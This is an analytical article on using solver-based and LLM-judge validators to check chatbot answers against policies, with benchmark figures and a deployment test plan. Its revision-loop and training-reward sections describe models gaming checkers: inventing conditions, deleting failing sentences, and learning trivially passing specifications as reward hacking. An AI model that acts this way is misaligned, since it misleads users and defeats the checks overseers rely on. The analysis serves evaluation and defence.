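Some checkers use the same label for "neither" and "both". *A Trust-Centric Neuro-Symbolic Architecture for Verifiable Large Language Model Claims* (Farrugia and Dingli, 2026) describes a checker that labels medical statements "verified", "falsified" or "indeterminate", with "indeterminate" covering both cases. Its evidence comes from a knowledge graph, a database of simple facts that each link two things by a relation, such as "aspirin is an anti-inflammatory drug". The graph has 98 facts from sources including the World Health Organization and the European Medicines Agency.

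ARc treats every rule as equally authoritative, whereas this system gives each fact a trust score between 0 and 1. The score is a weighted average of five measures: whether the fact has a valid digital signature, the source's reputation, how recent the fact is, how complete the record of its origin is, and how many independent sources confirm it. Let W⁺ be the highest score among the facts that support a claim and W⁻ the highest among those that contradict it. With the default settings, the verdict is:

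- verified if W⁺ > 0.5 and W⁺ − W⁻ > 0.3
- falsified if W⁻ > 0.5 and W⁻ − W⁺ > 0.3
- indeterminate otherwise

The system uses the highest score, not the sum, so that many poor sources can't outweigh one good source. It checked the claim that a common group of painkillers is safe for people with chronic kidney disease. An unsigned health blog supported the claim with a score of 0.244, but a signed fact from the European Medicines Agency contradicted it with a score of 0.739, so the verdict was "falsified". In an invented example, two official bodies disagree about a drug combination, with scores of 0.914 and 0.890. The difference is too small, so the verdict is "indeterminate".

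A claim with no evidence gets the same "indeterminate" label as a claim on which two authorities conflict. A user would need to search for evidence in the first case and consult an expert in the second. Farrugia and Dingli's system lists the sources behind each verdict, so a person can tell the two cases apart, but software that reads only the label can't. ARc's separate labels are more useful here.

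Their rule for claims with several parts is also debatable. If one part is false and another is indeterminate, the whole claim is labeled indeterminate, on the grounds that the system can't be confident about a claim with an unresolved part. But a claim that joins its parts with "and" is false if any part is false, even if another is unresolved. AWS's order, in which "invalid" is worse than "satisfiable", fits the logic better.

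Farrugia and Dingli ran the system on 50 medical claims, using formulas written by hand so that translation errors wouldn't affect the result. It verified 30, falsified 1 and left 19 indeterminate. They call the large indeterminate share an intended safety property, but they haven't yet compared the verdicts with correct ones, so it's unclear whether the system is suitably cautious or just lacks facts.

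The system verified all 7 of the simplest claims and all 9 that joined simple claims with "and". It couldn't determine any of the 12 conditional claims, such as the claim that patients with kidney failure shouldn't receive drugs that damage the kidneys. The graph stores facts about drugs but none about groups of patients. Company policies consist mostly of conditional statements, so a store of simple facts is a poor replacement for rules.

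Trust scores might still help with the premises. A start date from the personnel system deserves more weight than one an employee recalls in a chat message, and a validator that tracked the source of each premise could return "valid, based on the employee's own statement" instead of just "valid".

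## Acting on a verdict: serve, block, annotate, revise or ask

A verdict changes nothing by itself. ARc only reports what it finds, so an "invalid" answer reaches the customer just as a "valid" one does unless the company's own software stops it. AWS recommends an action for each label, and Bayless and colleagues suggest sending answers that don't pass to a support agent. The table combines their advice and adds a fallback where they give none:

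| Label | First action | If that doesn't work |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Serve the answer and log the proof | – |
| Invalid | Revise, using the rules it contradicts | Block it and pass the question to a person |
| Satisfiable | State the missing condition, or ask the user | Pass it to a person |
| Impossible | Ask the user about the conflicting facts | Pass it to a person and have the policy's owner check the rules |
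| Translation ambiguous | Ask the user which reading is right | Improve the variable descriptions |
| Too complex | Split the answer into shorter parts | Say that nobody could check it |
| No translations | Serve it if little depends on it | Pass it to a person |

### What speaks for each action

When an answer is valid, the application should check the list of untranslated text, then serve the answer and keep the evidence. AWS suggests logging the time, the question and answer, the premises and claims, the supporting rules, any earlier drafts, and the rule set version.

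A system should never serve an invalid answer unchanged. Blocking it is quick and safe but leaves the user's question unanswered. Revising it is usually better, because rules that prove a claim false also prove its negation, so the verdict already supplies most of the right answer. A block would have kept Air Canada from making Moffatt a false promise, but only a corrected answer would have explained that the request had to come before the trip.

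The chatbot has more choice when an answer is satisfiable. *Automated Reasoning checks rewriting chatbot reference implementation* (Buliani, 2026) describes an AWS sample application and uses the price of Amazon S3 storage as an example. The answer "$0.023 per gigabyte" is right in Virginia but not in Sydney, where the price is $0.025. The chatbot can ask where the user's data is, or it can give both prices and say which applies where. Giving both saves the user a step. Asking makes more sense when there are many cases, or when one short question settles the matter, such as "Do you work full time?" The chatbot shouldn't need to ask if the company already has the fact in its records.

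AWS allows a third option, serving the answer with a caveat that it may be incomplete. The caveat helps little unless it states the condition the answer depends on, because someone who reads "this may not apply to everyone" can't tell whether it applies to them.

The two scenarios the solver returns may differ in irrelevant details as well as in the missing condition, because the solver can pick values for every variable the premises leave open. For example, the employee might have a company car in only one of them. An application can test a suspected condition by adding it to the answer and running the check again. If "You are eligible if you work full time" comes back valid, no other condition is missing.

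When the verdict is "impossible", AWS advises asking the user first and suspecting the rules only if the problem persists. That is reasonable when a user has written that they are both full time and part time. It would only annoy the Ryanair passenger who was denied boarding, because their description of events was fine and the conflict was between two rules that covered their case. If the same two rules keep producing "impossible" findings for different customers, the rules are probably at fault, and a person should answer those customers until somebody fixes the rules.

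Ambiguous findings have a similar problem, because the ambiguity can come from the question or from the rule set. If an employee asks "Can they take leave?", the chatbot can reasonably ask who "they" are. But the translators may also disagree because two variables in the rule set overlap or a variable's description doesn't give a unit. If the chatbot then responds to "I've been here 2 years" by asking whether that means 24 months or 2 months, it will look broken.

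Passing a question to a person makes sense when rules conflict, when the question calls for judgement, or when several revisions haven't fixed the answer. This works only if enough people are available. The person should get the findings along with the question, since the contradicting rules may already point to the right paragraph of the handbook.

### When the check reaches no verdict

Sometimes the application has to choose between serving an unchecked answer (failing open) and withholding one that may well be right (failing closed). For the label "too complex", AWS suggests splitting the text or sending a message that the answer couldn't be verified. For "no translations", it suggests serving the answer unchecked or leaving it to other filters, although on another page of its documentation AWS calls the same label a warning signal.

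Each piece of advice suits some answers, because the label covers both greetings and unchecked promises. The choice should therefore depend on how much harm a mistake would do. If *p* is the probability that an unchecked answer is wrong, *W* the harm from a wrong answer and *R* the harm from withholding an answer, the company should withhold when *pW* > *R*.

Suppose that 5% of unchecked answers are wrong and that a clerk can deal with a withheld one for $4. The break-even cost of a mistake is then $80. If a mistake would cost about $650, as the Air Canada chatbot's did in damages, serving the unchecked answer has an expected cost of $32.50, so the application should withhold it. A mistake about the canteen's opening hours might cost $10, which makes the expected cost 50 cents. The 5% is uncertain because text that the translator can't express may be unusual in other ways too. The company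 should therefore estimate the error rate from a sample of such answers, not from its chatbot's overall record.

A check that never ran, because of a timeout or a badly marked request, also leaves the answer without a verdict. The software should retry the check and, if it still doesn't run, treat the answer like any other unchecked one. It should also show users which answers have passed. If checked and unchecked answers look the same, people will reasonably assume the company stands behind both.

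### Latency

A check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average and, without streaming, can't begin until the generator has finished, so the user sees nothing in the meantime. An answer that passes after three revisions has gone through four checks, which take 20 to 60 seconds, plus the time the generator needs to write each draft. AWS charges for every check, whatever the result.

Checking is faster with smaller rule sets, because the time grows with the number of variables. AWS also suggests storing results and reusing them for "identical or similar queries". Reuse is safe only when the text is identical and the rules haven't changed. Under the parental-leave rule, "I've been here 12 months" and "I've been here 13 months" get different verdicts, though they differ by one character.

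Another way to shorten the wait is to show the answer immediately and add the verdict when it arrives. This could work for a support agent who reads the screen before talking to a customer. It is riskier when customers read the answer themselves, because they may have bought the ticket by the time the correction appears.

*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research system that checks a model's reasoning while the model is still producing it. At intervals, the system copies the unfinished text and has a language model extract the facts that the checks need while generation continues. If a check fails, the system discards everything written since the copy, adds the checker's feedback and resumes from there. After five failed corrections, it returns "No solution". Only actions that change something, such as paying a refund, have to wait for their check to finish.

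Feedback given before the answer was finished worked better than feedback on the finished answer. With the same checks and the same limit of four attempts, interwhen solved 97.9% of a set of maze problems, while a version that checked only the final answer solved 88.8%. On a set of programming tasks, interwhen solved 76.5% and the other version solved 64.0%.

In its best-known result, on simulated telecom support, the score of a 30-billion-parameter model rose from 32% to 88%, but checks that a language model wrote from the company's policy raised it only to 42%. Most of the remaining gain came from rules that the researchers added after studying failed attempts, and from a check for whether the agent had done everything the user asked. One missing rule concerned data top-ups, for which the policy allowed at most 2 gigabytes but the test required exactly 2. On a set of safety tests with vaguer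 policies, the checks, which failed closed, also blocked some requests that the agent could have carried out safely.

### The revision loop

In a revision loop, the application sends the rejected answer and the finding to a language model, checks the new draft, and repeats until a draft passes or the application reaches its limit. AWS recommends a limit of two to five rounds. The prompt should contain the old answer, the label, the premises and claims, the contradicting rules and the policy text. AWS's template also tells the model to say what information is missing if it can't answer accurately without it.

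When there are several findings, Buliani's sample application handles the worst first. For ambiguous and satisfiable findings, the model can either rewrite the answer or ask the user up to five questions. If the user doesn't reply in time, the loop continues without the missing facts.

Bayless and colleagues tried a loop on policies from six businesses, with rule sets that people had already reviewed. Before any revision, ARc approved 9% of the answers. After three rounds, it approved 46%. How often a revision succeeded depended heavily on the label the answer started with:

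| Starting label | Valid within five rounds | Average rounds for those that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 83.3% | 2.40 |
| Satisfiable | 68.8% | 1.45 |
| No translations | 40.0% | 2.33 |
| Translation ambiguous | 24.6% | 1.71 |
| Impossible | 0.0% | – |

Most of these differences follow from what the labels mean. The negation of an invalid claim is always valid, and the contradicting rules help the model find it. For a satisfiable claim, neither "yes" nor "no" will pass, so the model has to add a condition. The scenarios help identify that condition, which probably explains why the successful revisions needed so few rounds.

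Rewording an ambiguous answer can make it pass if its wording caused the disagreement. A new answer won't fix an unclear question or a rule set with overlapping variables. It also may not help when text has no translation, because the rule set may lack a variable. Bayless and colleagues found that revising the rule set worked better for both ambiguous and untranslated text. When the verdict is "impossible", the premises contradict the rules whatever the answer claims, so rewriting helps only if the answer itself introduced the contradictory fact.

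The percentages are less precise than they look, because Bayless and colleagues don't give the number of answers behind each one. Five successes in six would produce 83.3%. "Valid" here means that ARc approved the final answer, not that a person found it correct. At 46%, a company with 1,000 such questions a day would still have to deal with 540 of them in some other way.

Feedback can also make a correct answer worse. Bayless and colleagues used a prompt that presents the feedback as an explanation of why the original answer "is incorrect". This is misleading when the answer was correct but the validator failed to approve it, as often happened in the Ryanair test.

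Bhat and colleagues worked out when checking is worthwhile despite such false alarms. In their model, a system without checks goes from right to wrong at each step with probability δ and recovers from wrong to right with probability γ. In the long run, it is right a share γ/(γ + δ) of the time. With checks, let *a* be the probability of staying right and *b* the probability of recovering:

*a* = β′(1 − δ) + (1 − β′)φ_safe

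*b* = βφ_fix + (1 − β)γ

β is the share of errors that the checker catches, and β′ is the share of correct steps that it leaves alone. Feedback repairs a real error with probability φ_fix, and a correct step survives a false alarm with probability φ_safe. Checking improves or at least does not harm the long-run result if *b*/(1 − *a*) is at least γ/δ.

A strong model with δ = 0.02 and γ = 0.2 is right 91% of the time without checks. Suppose the checker catches 80% of errors, feedback repairs 60% of those, and 70% of right steps survive a false alarm. If the checker passes 95% of right steps, the model is right 94% of the time. If it passes only half of them, the model is right 76% of the time, well below its accuracy without checks. These values are invented, and the formula doesn't transfer exactly to a chatbot, whose loop stops as soon as an answer passes. It still suggests telling the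 reviser that the answer "could not be proved" when the label is satisfiable or ambiguous, and reserving "incorrect" for answers that the rules contradict.

### Filtering errors and correcting them

Without a revision loop, a validator acts only as a filter. Suppose a generator gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a filter withholds 12 of the 20 wrong answers and 8 of the 80 right ones. It serves 80 answers, of which 72 are right. Accuracy among served answers rises from 80% to 90%, but the number of users with a right answer falls from 80 to 72. If a revision step then corrects 10 of the 20 withheld answers, 82 users have a right answer. The number of right answers served per question asked is called the yield. Any filter that withholds right answers lowers the yield unless a later step, such as revision, makes up the loss.

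InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test*, published in November 2026, tested six reliability layers on the extraction of data records. Voting between model outputs and having a model correct itself only withheld doubtful records and did not recover accuracy. Checks by ordinary code did better than paid models, and the quality of the first extraction limited the pipeline's yield. InfoQ recommends measuring yield as well as accuracy, replacing generation with exact lookups where possible, and fixing the extraction before adding more checks. For a rule checker, this last point means fixing missing variables and vague descriptions first, since a right answer that the translator can't express won't pass no matter how many rounds follow.

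Self-correction fails partly because models are lenient towards their own work. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) changed only which model did the checking, and kept the proposed solutions, the prompt and the decision rule the same. A model judged its own reasoning sound about ten times as often as an independent checker did, and this leniency made self-checking a net loss. ARc's loop has an advantage here because its feedback comes from outside the model that revises the answer. It is harder to establish whether the loop corrects answers or only gets more of them approved. Some of the rise in yield from 9% to 46% may come from answers that were already right, which the model only reworded until the translators agreed.

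### Revising until the checker approves

Revising an answer until it passes the checker selects for answers that pass, which may still be wrong. Each round is another chance for a mistake to get through. If a checker approves 2% of wrong answers, and each new draft is wrong in an unrelated way, the chance that a wrong draft passes during the first check or the five revisions that follow is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%.

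Bayless and colleagues ran such loops for up to ten rounds with ARc and with several LLM judges, on questions about published policy documents. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did all the revising. The two FACTS Grounding rows use an existing set of prompts for judging whether a document supports an answer. Human annotators had marked 14 of the questions as unanswerable from the document:

| Checker giving the feedback | Approved before revision | After one round | After up to ten rounds | Unanswerable questions approved, out of 14 |
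|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc | 10.5% | 15.5% | 23.6% | 1 |
| LLM judge, three calls | 23.8% | 68.2% | 77.6% | 9 |
| LLM judge, one call | 42.0% | 94.6% | 99.8% | 14 |
| FACTS Grounding, by passage | 38.7% | 93.1% | 100.0% | 14 |
| FACTS Grounding, structured output | 53.6% | 93.1% | 99.6% | 14 |

Three of the judges ended up approving nearly everything, including an answer to each of the 14 questions that the document doesn't answer. Some of those approvals may be defensible, because the study counts them all as mistakes, even if the revised answer admitted that the document doesn't say. Even so, a checker that approves everything after ten rounds no longer gives the user any information.

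The revisions still seem to have had some value. The three-call judge, which had no part in the revising, also approved more of the revised answers, 54.2% under the passage-by-passage prompt compared with 23.8% of the originals.

ARc approved only one of the 14 answers to unanswerable questions, which is a good result but weaker evidence than it seems, because ARc approved few answers of any kind. If it had approved answers to unanswerable questions at its overall rate of 23.6%, it would still have approved no more than one of the 14 about 12% of the time. Bayless and colleagues also report that other judges disputed the fewest approvals when ARc had given the feedback, but they count disputed approvals as a share of all answers, which favours a checker that rarely approves. The three-call judge accepted nearly the same share of each checker's approved answers: about 57% for ARc, 56% for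 the one-call judge and 54% for the passage-by-passage prompt.

A reviser can get a bad answer through the check even if the solver accepts only valid proofs. Suppose an employee with 18 months' service hasn't mentioned their hours, and "You are eligible" comes back as satisfiable. The reviser could correctly write "If you work full time, you are eligible", or it could write "As a full-time employee, you are eligible", which invents a fact. Both versions translate into the same premise and the same claim, so the loop accepts both as valid. To catch invented facts, ordinary code can list the premises added between the first draft and the last, and the application can then make sure that the answer presents each of them as a condition.

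A revision can also pass the check by leaving out part of the answer. If the employee asked about leave and pay, and the sentence about pay keeps failing, deleting it produces a valid answer to half the question. A low limit on rounds of revision reduces both problems. The company can also reduce them by testing the entire loop before launch with a set of questions that the policy doesn't answer.

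### Verdicts as a training reward

Some researchers use the checker's verdicts in training, so that the model learns to write output that passes. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) uses this method to translate written requirements into linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about order in time, such as "every request eventually gets a reply". The model writes several candidate formulas for each requirement, a symbolic program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. This produced formulas with the right meaning over 30% more often, in relative terms, than training on examples alone. A similar method might improve a validator's translator.

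A model can also learn to exploit a checker more thoroughly through training than through ten rounds of revision. In *Re:Form* (2025), a model was rewarded for writing program specifications that a verifier could prove. It learned to write specifications so weak that they passed trivially, much like the vacuous programs that Vempaty and colleagues counted. Partial credit can make rising scores misleading too, though less seriously. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gave partial credit to programs that compiled but didn't pass verification, and cautions that its rising reward doesn't by itself establish better verification ability.

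A chatbot rewarded for every "valid" label could learn to tell employees that they are either eligible or not eligible. ARc's logic warning would catch that sentence, but not a true, provable answer that doesn't address the question. Anyone who trains a generator on a validator's verdicts therefore needs people to grade a sample of the generator's answers, and has to keep those grades out of the training.

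## Measuring how well a validator works

Nearly all the published evidence on ARc's error rates comes from one test, ConditionalQA-logic, which Amazon's researchers built themselves. Their main result is a soundness above 99%, which is correct by their definition, but ARc approved only about one in seven right answers on the same test.

### The ConditionalQA-logic benchmark

The test starts from ConditionalQA, a public set of questions about British government guidance on subjects such as redundancy and grievances at work. Many of its answers hold only under certain conditions. For example, a worker can bring a family member to a grievance meeting if the employer's procedure allows it. Bayless and colleagues took 391 question-and-answer pairs about 59 documents. All but the 14 with unanswerable questions became the benchmark's valid items, and the researchers altered some of them to produce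 wrong answers:

| Label | Items | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 377 | The original answer with its conditions |
| Invalid | 112 | An answer reversed, or given the wrong conditions |
| Satisfiable | 56 | An answer with a necessary condition removed |
| Impossible | 4 | "Yes" and "no" merged under the same conditions |
| No translations | 14 | Questions that the document doesn't answer |

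Because language models can give different outputs for the same input, each system judged all 563 items three times, making 1,689 decisions. ARc used rule sets that it had drafted itself and that nobody had corrected. The scoring only separated "valid" from everything else, so a validator got full credit on an invalid answer even if it labelled the answer "satisfiable" or failed to translate it.

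These numbers come from the later version of the paper. CAV, a conference on computer-aided verification held in July 2026, lists the paper in its *Accepted Papers* under industrial experience reports and case studies. In the November 2025 version, Bayless and colleagues used 522 items and reported 99.2% soundness and 15.6% recall.

### What the 99% measures

With its default setting, which requires all three translations to agree, ARc made these decisions:

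| | Approved | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers (1,131) | 169 | 962 |
| Wrong answers (558) | 10 | 548 |

Several different scores follow from the same four counts:

- Soundness is one minus the false approvals divided by all decisions: 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%.
- Precision is the share of approved answers that are right: 169/179 = 94.4%.
- Recall is the share of right answers that ARc approved: 169/1,131 = 14.9%.
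- The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that ARc approved: 10/558 = 1.8%.
- Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were correct: 717/1,689, or about 42%.

In its launch notice, AWS advertised "up to 99% accuracy". On this benchmark, ARc detected 15% of the correct responses, and its accuracy in the usual sense was 42%. A program that approved every answer would have had an accuracy of 67%. Only ARc's soundness was near 99%. The notice doesn't name a measure or dataset, so the figure may come from another test, but it would mislead a customer who took it to mean that ARc recognises 99% of correct answers.

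A validator that rejects everything has 100% soundness because it never approves a wrong answer. Bayless and colleagues acknowledge that soundness rewards abstention, so they also report recall. They chose soundness over precision because of customer feedback. A company whose chatbot handles thousands of conversations a day wants to know how likely any one request is to end in a wrong approval.

The company can reasonably want that, but the person reading an approved answer needs precision. Suppose a chatbot gets 10,000 questions a day and answers 90% of them correctly. At the benchmark's rates, ARc would approve 1,363 answers, of which 18 would be wrong. That is a wrong approval on 0.18% of all requests, but an employee who reads an answer labeled "valid" would face a 1.3% chance that it is wrong. ARc would also fail to approve 7,655 correct answers.

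Soundness also depends on the chatbot. If 99% of a chatbot's answers are right, approving all of them gives a soundness of 99%, which meets Amazon's target without any validator. *Instantiation-Based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks Using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (Raza and Milic-Frayling) describes another solver-based verifier and reports its precision together with its coverage, the share of cases it can verify. A validator that raises its precision just by approving fewer answers lowers its coverage.

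### How precision depends on the generator

About a third of the benchmark's answers are wrong, and few companies would launch a chatbot that bad. The precision of 94.4% therefore has to be recalculated for a different generator. The easiest way is to use odds:

odds that an approved answer is right = odds that the generator is right × (recall / false-positive rate)

For ARc, recall divided by the false-positive rate is about 8.3. If half of the generator's answers are right, ARc's approval raises the odds that an answer is right from 1:1 to 8.3:1, a probability of 89.3%. For three LLM judges that must all agree, the ratio is about 6.0.

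| Generator's answers that are right | ARc's approvals that are right | Three judges' approvals that are right | ARc's soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98.7% | 98.2% | 99.8% |
| 67% (the benchmark) | 94.4% | 92.4% | 99.4% |
| 50% | 89.3% | 85.8% | 99.1% |
| 30% | 78.1% | 72.1% | 98.7% |

The two checkers differ by half a percentage point with a good generator, but with a bad one more than a fifth of ARc's approvals are wrong, even though its soundness still looks excellent. The 98.7% may be optimistic because the calculation assumes that recall and the false-positive rate are the same for every generator. They probably aren't, since a better generator's remaining mistakes are likely to be subtler.

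The same effect appears in real measurements. *Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) tested checkers on 900 answers in which people had marked every statement that the source didn't support. One checker, a small language model, judged whether the evidence supported every factual statement in an answer. It approved 16.0% of the unsupported responses to questions, but only 10.3% of the unsupported descriptions of structured data. Yet 4.8% of the question responses it approved were unsupported, compared with 26.0% of the descriptions it approved. The main reason is that about 17% of all the question responses were unsupported, compared with about 62% of all the descriptions.

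### ARc and the other checkers

Bayless and colleagues ran 13 other configurations on the same items. The LLM judges and the FACTS Grounding prompts used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the judges used the same set of labels as ARc. MiniCheck and RefChecker check an answer's individual claims, and SelfCheckGPT compares several sampled answers for disagreement. Proof of Thought, like Logic-LM and LINC, uses a language model to write logic for a solver.

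| Checker | Right answers approved, of 1,131 | Wrong answers approved, of 558 | Soundness | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, all three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% | 42% |
| ARc, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% | 93.2% | 16.9% | 44% |
| ARc, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% | 50% |
| Three LLM judges, all agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% | 53% |
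| Three LLM judges, two agree | 410 | 35 | 97.9% | 92.1% | 36.3% | 55% |
| One LLM judge | 400 | 35 | 97.9% | 92.0% | 35.4% | 55% |
| One LLM judge, extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% | 67% |
| FACTS Grounding, by passage | 798 | 85 | 95.0% | 90.4% | 70.6% | 75% |
| FACTS Grounding, structured output | 797 | 92 | 94.6% | 89.7% | 70.5% | 75% |
| FACTS Grounding, whole response | 991 | 274 | 83.8% | 78.3% | 87.6% | 75% |
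| MiniCheck | 954 | 195 | 88.5% | 83.0% | 84.4% | 78% |
| RefChecker | 860 | 137 | 91.9% | 86.3% | 76.0% | 76% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 976 | 118 | 93.0% | 89.2% | 86.3% | 84% |
| Logic-LM | 210 | 33 | 98.0% | 86.4% | 18.6% | 44% |
| Proof of Thought | 817 | 189 | 88.8% | 81.2% | 72.2% | 70% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9% | 98.7% | 6.6% | 37% |

Only ARc and LINC reach 99% soundness. LINC does so partly because it produced no usable logic in 696 of the 1,689 decisions, and each such failure counts as a rejection. Logic-LM failed in 1,149 decisions. ARc failed in only five, so its low recall comes from ambiguous translations and unproven claims instead.

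The 99% soundness threshold matters less than the table suggests. It isn't a good way to choose between checkers, because discarding approvals at random can help a checker reach it. If we randomly discarded 45% of the three unanimous judges' approvals, about 201 right approvals and 16.5 wrong ones would remain. Soundness would be 99.0% and recall 17.8%, which is higher than the recall of either ARc setting that passes the threshold. Random discarding leaves precision unchanged, and ARc's precision is two points higher than the unanimous judges'.

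The judge with extended thinking may be the stronger alternative to ARc. Its approvals were right 92.7% of the time, and it approved 622 correct answers, compared with ARc's 169. If a clerk must handle every answer that doesn't pass, those extra approvals could easily matter more than two points of precision.

### How much the samples can show

Ten of ARc's 179 approvals were wrong (5.6%), compared with 30 of the unanimous judges' 396 (7.6%). Even if every decision were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 2 points in the judges' favour to 6 points in ARc's. The benchmark therefore doesn't establish that an approval from ARc is more reliable than a unanimous approval from three judges.

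The decisions aren't independent either, because each item appears three times. ARc's 10 false approvals could come from ten different items or from as few as four. Items about the same document also share a rule set, and one bad rule can affect all of them. The decisions cover only 59 documents, so treating all 1,689 as independent understates the uncertainty.

The soundness figure has the same problem. If the decisions are independent, 10 false approvals are consistent with a true soundness between 98.9% and 99.7%. If the three runs always agreed, the lower end would be a little over 98%. The claim that soundness exceeds 99% is therefore plausible but uncertain.

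There is better evidence that ARc approves a smaller share of wrong answers than the judges do, 1.8% compared with 5.4%. If the decisions were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about once in 800 tests, but if the runs always agreed, it would do so about once in 16. Part of the gap exists because ARc approves fewer answers overall, both right and wrong. A proper comparison would require data on which items each system got wrong, which Bayless and colleagues haven't published.

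### What redundancy and the rules contribute

Requiring three translations to agree reduced false approvals from 27 to 10, but it also reduced correct approvals from 317 to 169. If ARc had made one translation and discarded approvals at random until 179 were left, about 14 would have been wrong. So about 13 of the 17 false approvals were removed simply because ARc approved fewer answers. The other 4 or so were removed because the translations disagreed more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

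The earlier run supports redundancy even less, since 93.8% of approvals were right with one translation and 92.6% with three. The evidence that redundancy makes an approved answer more trustworthy is weak, but it may still be worthwhile for the ambiguities it reports, which help people fix variable descriptions.

An experiment in the earlier run suggests that part of ARc's advantage comes from its rules and not from the solver. Bayless and colleagues gave three LLM judges the rules that ARc had extracted, either in place of the policy document or along with it. The judges used Claude Sonnet 3.7, and all three had to agree:

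| Checker (earlier run) | Right answers approved, of 1,047 | Wrong answers approved, of 519 | Soundness | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges with the document | 304 | 26 | 98.3% | 92.1% | 29.0% |
| Judges with the rules | 259 | 18 | 98.9% | 93.5% | 24.7% |
| Judges with both | 358 | 37 | 97.6% | 90.6% | 34.2% |
| ARc | 163 | 13 | 99.2% | 92.6% | 15.6% |

Judges that saw only the rules approved 96 more right answers than ARc and five more wrong ones, and their precision was slightly higher. Perhaps the rules help because they state each condition separately, whereas a condition in a long document is easy to overlook. The differences are too small to rank the two methods, and nobody has published the same comparison with newer models. A company that already has a tested rule set should try giving it to an LLM judge. If the judge works as well as the solver, the remaining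 reasons to use the solver would be that it produces a proof someone else can check and always gives the same result for the same translation.

### Artificial errors, uncertain labels and old judges

Most of the wrong answers in ConditionalQA-logic were made by mechanically altering right ones. Real chatbots make other mistakes, such as applying the rule for a different group of employees or inventing a deadline. Bayless and colleagues list this as a limitation and plan to test on natural errors. It isn't clear which way the altered answers bias the results, because a reversed "yes" is easy for a solver to catch, while a missing condition may be harder for a judge to catch than the average real mistake.

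The labels may contain errors too, and a validator that correctly rejects a wrong stored answer would lose points. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) examines nine public benchmarks about applying written policies, including ConditionalQA. In one question, a worker asks who can accompany her to a grievance meeting *other than* a colleague or trade union representative, and the stored answer includes both. In another, an employee asks whether a company may make people redundant without consulting them. The stored answer is an unconditional "yes", although the guidance tells employers always to consult.

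Both questions come from the development set that Amazon's researchers used. Xiao and Cai looked at selected cases and didn't estimate how common such errors are. On a closer reading, they decided that some of the errors they had suspected weren't errors. Even a few errors would matter, because one mislabelled item that ARc approved in all three runs would account for three of its 10 false approvals.

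Outsiders can't check the labels of the altered items, because Amazon hasn't released ConditionalQA-logic. Nearly all the researchers work for Amazon, which sells ARc. They chose the data, the measure and the settings of the competing systems. They also gave their LLM judge a long explanation of ARc's seven labels, taken largely from the service's documentation. The results could still be correct, and the researchers do report figures that make ARc look bad. But there appears to be no independent evaluation of ARc, even though anyone can buy access and test it on other data.

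The judges also date from 2025, and they were improving quickly. Between the two versions of the paper, the model used as the single judge with extended thinking changed from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5. The share of wrong answers it approved fell from 15.4% to 8.8%, while its recall barely changed (57.1% and 55.0%). Its ratio of recall to false-positive rate therefore rose from 3.7 to 6.3. ARc's ratio rose from 6.2 to 8.3, presumably in part because its translators are language models too. These comparisons are rough because the items differ slightly between the runs. A judge from late 2026 would probably do better than any in the table, but it's hard to guess whether the gap to ARc would narrow.

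Studies of newer models on related tasks give mixed evidence. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested 10 leading language models and five specialised guard models on applying safety policies written in the prompt. The models were far from reliable, especially when one rule depended on another or the policy defined new concepts. Checking one rule at a time helped. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) tested a checker that used only a language model on real rather than constructed files. The checker correctly marked 11 of 13 known exceptions to a lender's policy. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 98%. In one of the two misses, the model detected the exception but marked the rule as satisfied because the application already mentioned the exception. The checker also found problems that human reviewers had missed, such as missing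 collateral.

### A test plan for a new deployment

A company can't take its error rates from ConditionalQA-logic, because its policy, its chatbot and its customers' questions are all different. Bayless and colleagues' own airline test, in which recall was 45.5% after people had revised the rules, shows how far the numbers can move. For a chatbot that answers questions about parental leave, a test could go like this:

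1. Set the target before seeing any results, and express it as precision and recall. For example, at most 1 in 100 approved answers may be wrong, and at least 40% of right answers must pass. The cost of a mistake and the cost of a clerk's time should determine both numbers.

2. Collect questions that employees have really asked, and use the answers that the chatbot really gives. Add constructed cases for situations that are rare but important, such as exactly 12 months' service, an employee on probation, a missing fact, or a question that the handbook doesn't cover. Report the two groups separately, because only the real questions show how often errors occur in practice.

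3. Have two people who know the policy grade each answer without seeing the verdict, and let a third settle disagreements. Then re-examine the cases in which the validator and the graders differ, since the loan study shows that reviewers miss things. Re-examine a sample of the cases in which they agree as well. Otherwise every correction to the grades will favour the validator.

4. Keep the test questions away from anyone who edits the rules, and record the versions of the rule set, the prompts and every model. *AgentTrustCI* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents written in Java, recommends this for LLM judges and warns that fixed versions still don't guarantee identical outputs.

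5. Work out how many answers the test needs. To be 95% confident that at most 1% of approved answers are wrong, the graders must find no mistakes in 299 independent approvals, or at most one in 473. If the validator approves 13.6% of answers, as ARc would with a generator that is right 90% of the time, 299 approvals take about 2,200 questions. People don't have to grade them all. They can grade every approved answer and a random sample of the rest, then scale the sample up to estimate recall.

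6. Run the alternatives on the same questions, including a current LLM judge with the handbook, the same judge with the rules, and no checker at all. Compare them at settings where they approve about the same number of answers. The comparison with no checker can be sobering. One of the checkers that Alpay and Alpay tested ran almost without technical errors, yet 33.8% of the answers it approved were unsupported, compared with 33.6% of all the answers.

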